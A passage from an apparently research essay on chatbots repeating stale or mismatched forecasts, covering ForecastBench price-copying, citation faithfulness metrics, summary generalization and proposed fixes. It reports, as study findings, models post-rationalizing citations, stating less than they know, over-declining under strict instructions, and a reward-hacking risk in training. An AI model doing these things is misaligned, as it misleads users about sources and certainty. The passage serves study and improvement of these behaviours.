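Attempts to reverse the poisoning inside two smaller models mostly failed. Ahmed and colleagues replaced each model's internal values at the end of the prompt with those from a run without the outdated document. This restored the preference for the current answer in only 1 of 39 cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 2 of 37 for Llama-3.1-8B.

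### Old pages next to new ones

A search often returns old and new pages together. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions based on facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Adding outdated passages to current ones cut the scores of three open-weight models by at least 20%, even though the prompt gave today's date and the date each document last changed, and told the models to prefer the newest information. Models did worse with only outdated passages than with no relevant passages, because in the latter case they tended to answer that they didn't know.

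These results seem to conflict with MisleadQA, where the right sentence nearly cancelled the effect of the out-of-scope one. The results probably differ because MisleadQA's out-of-scope sentences name the date they describe, while an old encyclopedia entry often reads like a statement about the present. Such an entry contradicts the current one, much as MisleadQA's false sentences contradicted the right ones.

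Forecasts can be dated or undated. "There is a 40% chance of an early election this year" contradicts a newer, different forecast unless the reader knows when it was written. Including the date, as in "On 1 January, traders put the chance of an early election at 40%", removes the contradiction. If the comparison holds for forecasts, undated ones should mislead models more than dated ones, even when a current forecast is also available.

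Sorting pages by date before the model reads them helps somewhat. Ahmed and colleagues built a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results. It weighted a document's recency and its similarity to the question equally, with a small bonus for documents that mentioned replacing earlier guidance. For each question, it chose from three documents, one current and two outdated.

With correct dates, the re-ranker cut poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in tests of Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o on law and medicine. The largest drop was from 64% to 54%, and the rate stayed above 50% in all four tests. Without dates, the effect ranged from a 4.0-point drop to a 1.1-point rise. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never put the current document first. This would be a serious weakness for market prices, which copied pages can misdate.

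### Ten-day-old prices in ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tests forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. Four of its nine question sources were prediction markets and similar sites, such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Many models answered the questions from these sites twice, once with only the question and once with the site's own forecast as well. That forecast dated from the day the questions were compiled, ten days before the models' answers were due. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Brier score on these questions improved from 0.133 without the earlier forecast to 0.107 with it. Some of the improvement comes from the scoring, which compared answers to unresolved questions with the site's latest forecast and so favoured models that stayed close to it.

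Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger write in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that several models "simply copy" the forecasts they receive. They report that GPT-4.5 gave exactly the supplied market forecast on 26 of 122 questions and typically differed from it by half a percentage point. The correlation between its forecasts and the market's was 0.994, where the maximum is 1.

Not all models copy the price this closely, but nearly all move their forecasts towards it when they are given it. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) compares 46 pairs of runs from July 2024 that differed only in whether the model saw the price. Seeing the price moved forecasts closer to it in all 17 model families, by a median of 7.7 percentage points.

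In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) also analysed later rounds, using a scale on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged, so their adjustments made the forecasts worse on balance. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 correlated with the market price at above 0.95, and nine at above 0.99. Dominus warns that a close match doesn't prove copying, because a system could have looked up a newer price itself.

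The supplied price belonged to the same question, so ForecastBench tests the effect of age, not scope mismatch. In Dominus' figures for 3,175 resolved questions, the ten-day-old prices were less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for prices on the day the forecasts were due. If the newer prices are sound probabilities, the difference of 0.0076 corresponds to a typical price change of about 9 percentage points in ten days.

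A model that cannot search has no information about which way the price has moved since it was recorded, so repeating it is close to the best available answer. The benchmark also accepts only a number, so the model cannot mention the price's age. Neither reason applies to a chatbot, which can look the price up again and tell the user how old it is.

But more recent information didn't necessarily help. Karger and colleagues also gave some models news articles along with the earlier forecast. GPT-4o's Brier score (lower is better) on market questions was 0.084 with the news and 0.069 without it. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may use news better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) rates the best AI systems roughly level with the best human forecasters.

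It isn't clear how much these newer systems rely on market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that sells human forecasts, argues that nobody has established whether they forecast independently. It cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. The system's explanation of one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Relying on trackers is sensible if they are current and cover the same decision. Human forecasters in ForecastBench saw the earlier prices too, and Dominus quotes one who thought a price of 36% was "about right".

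The human forecasters, however, did add information beyond the price. Vaticinus Research, whose authors also develop forecasting systems, measured how much adding a forecast to the price improved predictions of the outcomes. The models' forecasts added almost nothing, whether or not the models had seen the price. The superforecasters' forecasts added roughly 75 times as much, although this comparison rests on a single round of questions. Inattention and misplaced trust may therefore matter less for forecasts than for facts. A model that repeats an old price may have had no better estimate of its own, whereas GPT-5.5 abandoned medical answers that it could recognize as correct.

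## Does a citation show that the number answers the question?

A chatbot can repeat an old or mismatched forecast and still cite it correctly. Suppose that on 1 December the chatbot in the early-election example answers, "Forecasters give a 40% chance that someone will call an early election in Country X this year", and links to the page from 1 January. Whether this is a good citation depends on the test used to judge it.

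| Test | What it checks | Result for the 40% answer |
|---|---|---|
| Citation support | Whether the cited page backs the sentence | Pass: the page gives the same number for the same event and year |
| Faithfulness | Whether the model drew on that page to write the sentence | Pass: the model copied the number from the page |
| Applicability | Whether the page's claim holds for the question asked, at the time it is asked | Fail: the forecast is eleven months old and is about calling an election, not holding one |

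Most research on chatbot citations measures support. Many papers call this "faithfulness", which makes the first two tests easy to confuse. A relayed forecast usually passes the support test, unlike invented citations such as those in Polymarket's timelines.

### Did the model use the page it cites?

A model can produce an answer from its training and then look for a page that supports it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They consider a citation faithful only if the page supports the statement and helped cause the model to make it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) looks for the same problem in legal reasoning, where a model can cite a real and accurate authority that its verdict doesn't depend on.

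Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to give cited answers. They took a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a page that the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered page in 12% of cases when the page was random, and in 57% when it was a relevant page the model had not cited before. These rates cover only the cases where the phrase reappeared in the new answer.

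Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and counted every case. On three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9–15% of citations moved to a relevant page that the model had not cited before. A control with no added phrase exposed a flaw in another version of the test, which used pages that the answer already cited for something else. Because the model had cited all of these pages before the phrase was added, the fact that it cited 79–90% of them afterward doesn't show that the phrase attracted the citations.

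Khan and Bhuyan tested three search models that developers had built by training Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correct answers. None of them produced clearly more faithful citations than the original model.

A citation that moves to another page doesn't prove that the answer came from memory, because the model may have read the right page and then chosen its link by matching words. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested for memory more directly by replacing a fact, such as a year, with a false one throughout the retrieved pages. A model that still gave the original value must have remembered it. Across six models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, 1.2–15.7% of testable claims came from memory. The four largest models attached a citation to 89–100% of these claims, about as often as they did to claims taken from the pages.

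Abbas and colleagues then tested whether software that measures citation support could pick out the remembered claims, and it did no better than chance. The researchers had removed the original value from every page, so no page agreed with those claims. This doesn't fit their explanation for the result, which is that models choose pages that agree with what they have written. The software seems to have missed a changed fact in text that otherwise matched. A checker with this weakness could also miss a changed deadline.

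Faithful citation, meaning that the model actually used the source it cites, matters for forecasts mainly because of the date the forecast was made. If a model remembers "40%" from training and links to a page published today, the user will probably assume that the number is current. But more faithful citation would not stop models from relaying forecasts. When GPT-4.5 exactly repeated ten-day-old market prices in ForecastBench, it was probably relying on its source as closely as a model can.

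### How to compute citation recall and precision

The standard measures of citation support come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. ALCE uses an entailment model *φ*, a program that compares two texts and returns 1 if the first implies the second and 0 if not. *C* denotes all the passages cited for a sentence *s*, joined into one text.

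A sentence has a citation recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and *φ*(*C*, *s*) = 1, and 0 otherwise. An answer's recall is the average over its sentences.

Citation precision scores each citation. A citation *c* gets 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if both of these hold:

- *φ*(*c*, *s*) = 0, so the citation doesn't support the sentence by itself.
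- *φ*(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1, so the other citations support the sentence without it.

With the January page as its only citation, the chatbot's answer scores 100% on both recall and precision. If the chatbot had also linked the sentence giving the 40% figure to an article about Country X's constitution, precision would fall to 50%, because only one of the two citations would support that sentence. Recall would still be 100%, because the January page supports the sentence. Neither formula includes the user's question, so neither score can reflect a mismatch between the question and the forecast.

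Gao and colleagues tested a system that copies the top search result and cites it, and its citation scores on the ALCE benchmark were almost perfect. It scored worse on ALCE's other measures, because the whole passage was much longer than a human answer and its first two sentences alone left out required facts. A relayed forecast is short and leaves out no obvious fact, so these measures would be less likely to detect it. ALCE also measures correctness against reference answers, but a question about the future has no reference answer until it resolves.

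Better citation scores don't necessarily mean better answers. In one test, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question, and Gao and colleagues kept the one with the highest citation recall. Average recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8%, but correctness barely changed, going from 40.4% to 40.2%. The scores do measure support fairly well, since they matched human judgments 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision.

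*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) compared how often well-chosen and less well-chosen sources supported the claims that cited them. A small model wrote research briefs using either papers that experts had cited on the same topic or papers that a search had returned. When the model could read 1,500 characters of each paper, the sources supported 58% of its cited claims in both cases, even though about a third of the papers it cited from the search were not among those the experts had cited.

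### Does it help to give the checker the question?

ALCE automates part of an older framework from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), in which human judges interpret each answer in the context of the conversation. In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers, "he was 25 years old". The judges first work out the full claim, that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released, and then decide whether it is true according to the source. They also interpret the claim as of a stated time.

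This framework would flag some relayed forecasts as unsupported. If the chatbot answered only "40%", the full claim would be that, on 1 December, Country X had a 40% chance of holding an early election this year. The January page doesn't support that. But if the chatbot wrote, "On 1 January, forecasters gave a 40% chance that someone would call an early election this year", the page would fully support the sentence. The user would learn the forecast's age, but might still not notice that it was about calling an election, not holding one.

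Newer checkers are often language models, and some are given the user's question but aren't required to consider whether the source answers it. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), the prompt includes the question, but the checker has to judge only how well a snippet supports a statement. One prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) also includes the question, but the checker has to judge only whether the snippet contains key information from the statement.

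*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) uses one five-point scale for whether a snippet supports the claim and another for whether it is relevant to the question. But relevance is a looser standard than applicability. The relevance scale doesn't mention dates, deadlines or conditions, so a rater could reasonably give the January page 4 out of 5, for "directly related and helpful".

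Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, gave their checker the question and every page the search had returned, including those the answer didn't cite. Its ratings of individual statements correlated at 0.73 with human ratings, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier method tested. Such a checker could mark down a January forecast if the search had also found one from November. But it uses the question mainly to identify sentences that just repeat it, and if the search found no other forecast, it has nothing to compare the January one with.

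### Citation mistakes inside deep research systems

Deep research systems divide the work among several AI agents. Some search and summarize, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced citation mistakes in three such systems on 20 research tasks. They sampled up to ten sentences per agent on each task and compared each sentence with the material the agent had received.

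The method sorts mistakes into four types. An agent can state something its material doesn't support, rely on material that had no citation, leave out its own citation, or give citations that cover only part of the claim. On a sample of 50 sentences, the method's labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

Agents that handled one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, in 0.9–14.9% of the sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the error rate was 62% for summaries that combined all the pages from a search and 71% for the notes based on them. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. Roughly 31% of its errors were unsupported claims, and the rest were citation mistakes. Two simple changes, including an instruction to avoid uncited material, raised citation recall by 5%.

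A forecast could lose its date or deadline at any of these stages, and this method might not detect the loss. If a summary reduces "40% as of 1 January" to "40%", the original page still supports the summary. The orchestrator that repeats the undated number would also pass, because it accurately reports what it received. The method is useful for finding where a system loses its sources, but an audit of forecasts would also have to check whether each stage kept the date and resolution criteria.

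### When models exaggerate how closely a source fits

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) comes closer to measuring whether a cited source applies to the question. Zyskind asked models whether anyone had already studied a research question, and compared their descriptions of the papers they cited with what those papers covered. Some questions came from changing parts of a question that a published paper had answered, such as its setting, method or outcome. Zyskind counted a claim as wrong if the model described a paper as answering the question, or as differing from it in only one core part, when the paper differed in several.

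Among papers that differed from the question in several core parts, the models made this mistake 48% of the time for the paper the question came from and 6% of the time for others. The source that looked closest was therefore the most likely to mislead them. If the pattern holds for forecasts, a prediction market on whether an early election will be called would be more likely to mislead a model than a general article about the country's politics.

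The models could usually detect these mistakes. When Zyskind asked them to check the papers separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. In MisleadQA, models also often used evidence that they correctly identified as inapplicable when asked about it separately.

Across 22 models, the more capable ones classified questions as studied or unstudied more accurately, but had a larger gap between those classifications and their ordinary answers. GPT-6-Astra correctly classified 98% of 40 questions from newly accepted papers as unstudied, but stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers.

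Under Zyskind's standard, a paper can differ in one core part and still count as a close match. That would be too lenient for forecasts, because a single difference can change a probability greatly, as the deadline did in Polymarket's contracts on a US strike on Iran.

### Summaries that lose their limits

A model can also broaden a claim by dropping the words that limited it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for summaries that broadened a conclusion by replacing a quantity with a statement about a whole group, putting a past result in the present tense, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

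DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions of the texts they summarized in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries after a simple request and 80 after an instruction to avoid inaccuracies.

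The change of tense matters most for forecasts, because it can make an old probability look current. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test forecasts, and some of the changes they counted would be harmless in ordinary writing. The newest models they tested date from March 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models.

The most closely related newer evidence comes from medicine. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about clinical guidelines and told them to back every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 supplied a quotation for 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. For the best model, the figure was 78.3%. Zhang and colleagues also classified the ways in which quotations failed to fully support claims.

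| Problem | Claims, all 14 models together |
|---|---|
| The claim adds something the quotation doesn't cover | 2,725 |
| The claim makes a recommendation stronger | 293 |
| The claim widens the scope, for example from diabetic patients to all patients | 115 |
| The claim turns an association into a cause | 12 |

Widened scope therefore accounted for about 4% of the shortfalls, and for 1.6% of the 7,049 claims with a valid quotation. This is encouraging, though the task was very different from writing free summaries. Zhang and colleagues also generated each question from a guideline section that answered it, which made it easy to find advice that applied. A model that accurately quoted advice for adults to someone asking about a child could still receive full marks for support. The researchers warn that a fully supported claim may be wrong because its source is outdated.

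Models find some distorted citations harder to classify than others. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, built a set of 1,453 scientific citations and sorted the incorrect ones into nine types. Some are simple, such as a changed number, while others require a closer reading, such as a claim about all social media that cites a study of Twitter. All eight models they tested did worst on the types that depend on meaning. When the models reasoned before answering, their average score rose by 13 points out of 100 for naming the type of error, but by only 1.4 points for deciding whether a citation was wrong.

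The same distinction applies to forecasts. A checker should easily notice if a chatbot changes 40% to 50%, but may miss it if the chatbot drops the condition "if the bill passes". None of the nine types covers an accurate citation that doesn't answer the reader's question, because the data pairs each claim with a source and contains no questions.

### Do readers check for themselves?

A link lets readers open the page and check a forecast's date and rules, so one could argue that it solves the problem. This is a real advantage over an answer without a link. In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of those who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links, and another 37% said they sometimes did. Many also said they checked answers about health and politics against traditional sources.

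Browsing records suggest much less clicking than the survey does. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses browsing data from 900 US adults who agreed to share it, covering nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. People clicked a link inside the AI summary in just 1% of visits to pages that had one, according to a Pew passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*. This is a share of visits, whereas the survey counts people, so someone who honestly says they "sometimes" click may still ignore nearly every link. People may also check chatbot answers more often than search summaries, which appear whether or not the user wants them.

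The available figures on how often chatbot users click through to sources are self-reported. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of news audiences, 42% of chatbot users said they always or often clicked through to original sources, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The Decoder puts the figure at 4%, but as a share of all respondents in 27 markets. The two figures are compatible because about 10% of people use chatbots for news each week. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users in an Ipsos study for a British publishers' association said they clicked through to links. Publishers have an interest in this result because they lose traffic when people don't click.

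To check a forecast, a reader must do more than click the link. They must also find the as-of date, which may not be on the page, and compare the resolution criteria with their own question. None of these studies measured how many readers do that. Someone who opens the January page to confirm the 40% will find that number and may become more confident in the wrong answer.

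## How can models be made to flag a mismatch or correct for it?

Few people open the pages that chatbots cite, so the answer itself has to give a forecast's date and explain how the forecast differs from what the user asked for. Developers can encourage this through a model's instructions, the data its search tool returns and its training. Hardly anyone has tested these changes on forecasts that models repeat from other sources. Most of the evidence comes from forecasting contests and from attempts to train models to answer "I don't know" when they lack the information.

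### What to answer when no forecast fits exactly

A model that finds only an old or mismatched forecast still has several reasonable options.

| Response | When it fits | In the early-election example |
|---|---|---|
| Quote the forecast with its date and question | The forecast is recent and nearly matches, or the user wants to know what others think | "On 1 January, forecasters gave a 40% chance of a call this year" |
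| Give a limit | The forecast is current and its question is narrower or wider than the user's | On 2 January: "At most 40%, because a vote requires a call" |
| Adjust the number | The effect of the difference is easy to calculate | On 1 December: "About 4% for a call by the end of the year" |
| Make a new forecast | News has overtaken the old one, or nothing close exists | Look up the election law, polls and upcoming votes in parliament |
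| Ask what the user means | Different readings lead to very different numbers | "Do you mean calling an election or holding one?" |
| Decline to give a number | The model has no useful evidence | Rarely necessary here |

A limit based on an old forecast may no longer hold. When a question has only two likely meanings, answering both is usually quicker than asking the user to clarify. Models should rarely decline to answer. In MisleadQA, strict instructions easily led models to decline questions they could have answered.

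A poor answer on 1 December would be:

> There is a 40% chance that Country X will hold an early election this year.

A good answer would be:

> An early election by 31 December is very unlikely, probably under 1%. Nobody has called one, and Country X usually votes about 45 days after a call, so even a call today would mean a vote in January. The chance that someone calls one by 31 December is roughly 4%, by my estimate. The only forecast I found put the chance of a call by then at 40%, but it dates from 1 January.

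The good answer starts with a number that answers the user's question. It mentions the old forecast last, so that a user who sees the 40% elsewhere knows why it differs. The model had to look up two facts: that nobody had called an election and how long campaigns last. Without the second fact, it could still have said "at most about 4%". It should also have checked the calendar, because a budget vote on 15 December could make the 4% far too low.

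### Revising a price instead of copying it

Many models in ForecastBench stayed close to the market price they received. *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different instruction would help on "mention markets", where people bet on whether someone will say a certain word. GPT-5.1 forecast 856 such markets run by Kalshi on earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss their results with investors. It used information from a week before each call. One of the researchers works for Kalshi.

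| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with only the question | 0.2635 |
| With news and the company's previous call | 0.1991 |
| With the market price as well | 0.1674 |
| With the price and an instruction to revise it | 0.1470 |
| Market price alone | 0.1402 |
| 70% market price, 30% revised forecast | 0.1392 |

The model's instructions were to decide whether the price was too high, too low or fair, and to lean towards the price when unsure. Kim and colleagues credit the improvement to reasoning about the price. Staying closer to the price would also have improved the score, because the price was more accurate than the model. But that can't fully explain the improvement, because the revised forecasts were better calibrated than the price itself. Their probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 5.1 percentage points on average, compared with 6.5 for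 the price.

The revisions helped most when traders were unsure. In 70 markets, the price and the revised forecast were on opposite sides of 50%. The revised forecast was closer to the outcome in 22 of the 38 markets where the price was between 50% and 70%, but in only 6 of the other 32.

Mixing the two forecasts limits the damage from a bad revision. If the price is 45% and the model's forecast is 80%, the mixture is 0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 80% = 55.5%. The mixture beat the price alone by only 0.001, which could easily be luck, since the 856 markets covered just 70 calls.

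*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gain on a wider range of subjects. In the system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, several AI agents research a question independently. A supervisor then looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. On 1,610 questions from busy markets, the system had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market price 0.111. The best mixture of the two gave the price about two-thirds of the weight and scored 0.106. So adding a less accurate forecaster to the market price can still improve on the price alone, if the forecaster makes different mistakes.

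On 76 easier questions from ForecastBench, mixing in the price made the system's forecasts slightly worse. This is weak evidence against mixing, because the system had apparently already received the price on those questions. Without the price as an input, it scored 0.085 instead of 0.075.

Both studies used the latest price for exactly the same question. An older price deserves less weight, and a simple model shows roughly how much less. If two estimates have unrelated errors, the best mixture weights each by the inverse of its average squared error. Suppose a model's own forecasts are typically off by 10 percentage points and fresh prices by 6.5. The price should then get

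10² / (10² + 6.5²) = 70%

of the weight. The ten-day-old prices in ForecastBench had typically moved by about 9 points. Adding 9² to the price's squared error reduces its weight to 45%. A scope mismatch can be treated in the same way if the model has some idea of how much the difference matters, although a known limit or a calculation is better when one is available.

Alur and colleagues found that models also tend to hedge, often saying 60% when 85% would be justified and 95% when the outcome is certain. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying the log odds by about 1.73, which turns 10% into 2.2%. A chatbot that says "10%, to be safe" when there is no time left to hold an election needs this kind of correction. Applying it to a copied market price would be a mistake, because the price doesn't come from a model that hedges.

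### Making a new forecast

Until recently, a chatbot that couldn't find a suitable forecast had little else to offer. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a practical way to generate a new one. The blogger asked FutureSearch's forecasting system how likely the US rate of respiratory infections was to halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, used $8 in credits, cited 212 sources and answered 7%.

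A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question. Nobody will know how good these forecasts were until 2040. FutureSearch had also offered the blogger the trial. But all three forecasts were up to date and addressed the user's own question. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a team of human superforecasters would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks.

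The best such systems are now about as accurate as skilled people on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he judges that they are now close. The choice of system still matters, since a team of all 274 bots in Wilson's comparison lost to the professionals by 12 points.

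An ordinary chatbot may not do as well, since Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised systems. He also reports that AI forecasters are less proven on conditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that they did significantly worse on these, and experts there still rated them below superforecasters in November. So making a new forecast helps less when the found forecast has the wrong condition than when it has the wrong deadline. Forecasts of AI progress are also weak. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and AI has since solved one.

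New forecasts also depend on good searches. Alur and colleagues ran their system on live markets in August 2025, without access to market prices. On the 64 markets that closed within days, it had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. A chatbot that makes up a new number without searching could do worse than one that repeats an old forecast.

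Spending five minutes and $8 on a full forecast makes sense for a business decision, but not for every casual question. A chatbot could first check whether the event has already happened and how much time is left, then offer a full forecast if the user needs one. On 1 December, for example, the date alone is nearly enough to answer the early-election question. Any new forecast should include its date and exact question, because another chatbot may find it months later.

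### What the search tool should pass on

A model can't flag a date or condition that it never receives. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), an Oxford thesis, gives a rough idea of how unreliable market prices in AI-written summaries can be. Models from the AI search company Perplexity summarised web information about 512 busy Polymarket markets, at two lengths. In a note added in October 2026, Levy reports that one summary contained the current price, seven contained figures close to it, and ten contained old prices that were substantially different. These 18 figures are a small sample from background summaries, and the models had not been asked to report the odds. The rate of outdated prices in chatbot answers could be higher or lower.

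The same thesis shows that giving a model the full resolution criteria isn't always enough. One market was on whether Israel or Iran would break their ceasefire by 11 July 2025. The model received the complete rules and an October summary incorrectly stating that strikes on 24 June had already settled the market as Yes. It gave a probability of 100%, while the market was trading at 0.6%. The market's status and latest price would have revealed the mistake.

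A search tool could pass on each forecast as a short record.

| Field | Early-election example | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question | Will anyone call an early election in Country X by 31 December? | Confusing a call with a vote |
| Full criteria, including any condition and the deciding source | A decree dissolving parliament counts | Missing an exception in the rules |
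| As-of date | 1 January | Treating an old forecast as current |
| Date of retrieval | 1 December | Mistaking this date for the as-of date |
| Start date and deadline | 1 January to 31 December | Misreading "this year" |
| Status | Open | Quoting a settled or annulled question as a live forecast |
| Last trade or individual forecast | 30 December | Mistaking an inactive page for a fresh consensus |

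Large models' near-perfect results with stated expiry dates suggest that they can use such information when it is explicit. A market's status needs its own field because the market can settle well before its deadline. If a page is about "a strike by 31 December" and the strike happens in February, the question will still look open in June to a model that sees only the deadline.

Prediction markets could supply all of this directly, but news articles and copied pages often can't. Working out a page's date afterwards is difficult. Alur and colleagues limited their searches to pages from before a certain date and estimated that about 1.65% of the results still contained later information. They also had a language model check 502 sets of search results for such leaks. It found 16 of the 25 real ones and raised 65 false alarms. When a tool can't establish the as-of date, it should leave the field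 empty as a signal for the model to be careful. Filling in the retrieval date instead would make an old forecast look new.

An interface can show the most important fields even if the model omits them. For example, a chatbot could display "40% · Will anyone call an early election by 31 December? · As of 1 January", with a link to the rules, which ChatGPT's World Cup cards lacked. The card could also update the price when the user reopens the conversation, and replace it with the result once the market settles. A card alone would leave users to notice the difference between "call" and "hold" themselves, so the model would still need to flag it.

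### Training on questions that differ in one part

To learn when a difference matters, a model needs examples of both cases. One way to create them is to keep the retrieved forecast the same and change one part of the user's question at a time. For example, the forecast might give a 40% chance, as of 1 January, of a call by 31 December.

| User's question | Asked on | What changed | Good response |
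|---|---|---|---|
| Will anyone call an early election this year? | 2 January | Nothing | Quote 40% with its date |
| Will there be a snap-election call this year? | 2 January | Only the wording | Quote 40% with its date |
| Will anyone call an early election this year? | 1 December | Time of asking | Flag the age and estimate about 4% |
| Will Country X hold an early election this year? | 2 January | Event | Flag the difference and say "at most 40%" |
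| Will anyone call an early election by 30 June? | 2 January | Deadline | Flag the difference and estimate about 22% |
| Will anyone call one this year if the budget fails? | 2 January | Condition | Explain that 40% doesn't assume a failed budget |

The first two rows are as important as the others because, without them, a model could get full marks by flagging every forecast. Varying one part at a time also makes it harder for the model to rely on shortcuts such as how similar two questions sound, since changing a word can leave the meaning the same, while changing a date can completely alter the probability.

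Real markets could supply much of this material. Gebele and Matthes found matched pairs across platforms, and Polymarket has listed many deadlines for a US strike on Iran. For old forecasts, developers could pair a market's past price with its current one and have the model make a correction only if the price has moved by more than a few points. This would teach the model to respond to changes in the probability rather than to the forecast's age alone.

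The same price histories could teach models to revise forecasts. A developer would give the model an old price and the news since then, and reward it for getting close to the current price. Levy's results suggest that prices make good training targets. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to match them, came closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much more capable model from 2024. When Levy instead rewarded models according to what eventually happened, in a different set-up, they learned to answer 50% to everything. A single outcome is a noisy signal, because an excellent 40% forecast looks wrong whether or not the event happens. Developers would need to remove the current price from the training material, because otherwise the easiest way for the model to earn the reward would be to copy that price.

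### When is a flag worth its cost?

A flag takes up space and attention, and a needless one may make a good forecast seem unreliable. Let *h* be the harm from a needless flag, *c* the harm from relaying a mismatched forecast without a flag, and *q* the probability of a mismatch.

| | Forecast fits the question | Forecast doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | −*h* | 0 |
| Model doesn't flag it | 0 | −*c* |

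Flagging costs (1 − *q*)*h* on average, and staying silent costs *qc*. A flag pays when (1 − *q*)*h* < *qc*, which means

*q* > *h* / (*h* + *c*)

If repeating a mismatched forecast without a flag is four times as bad as flagging one unnecessarily, the model should flag any forecast with more than a 20% chance of being mismatched. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

Developers could use the table directly to set rewards in training. They know which part of each training question they changed, so a grader can check whether the answer mentions it. A caveat like "Forecasts may be out of date" should earn nothing, because it would fit any answer.

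The two penalties depend on the situation. A date in brackets takes almost no space, so its *h* might be 0.1 instead of 1, which lowers the threshold to 2.4%. It therefore makes sense to date nearly every forecast, but to explain a possible scope mismatch only when one is fairly likely. A missed mismatch also does more harm the larger it is. Under the Brier score, repeating 40% when the right number is 4% adds 0.13 to the score on average, over 300 times as much as when the right number is 38%.

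Some researchers already use a similar threshold to train models to say "I don't know". *TIAR* (2026) describes a method by Wu and colleagues in which the user sets a risk level *t* between 0 and 1, and the model earns 2*t* − 1 for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, answering earns 2*p* − 1 on average, where *p* is the chance of being right, so the model does best to abstain when *p* is below *t*. If *t* is 0.8, it does best to abstain when the chance of being wrong is above 20%, the same threshold as in the example with *h* = 1 and *c* = 4.

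### Why rewarding accuracy isn't enough

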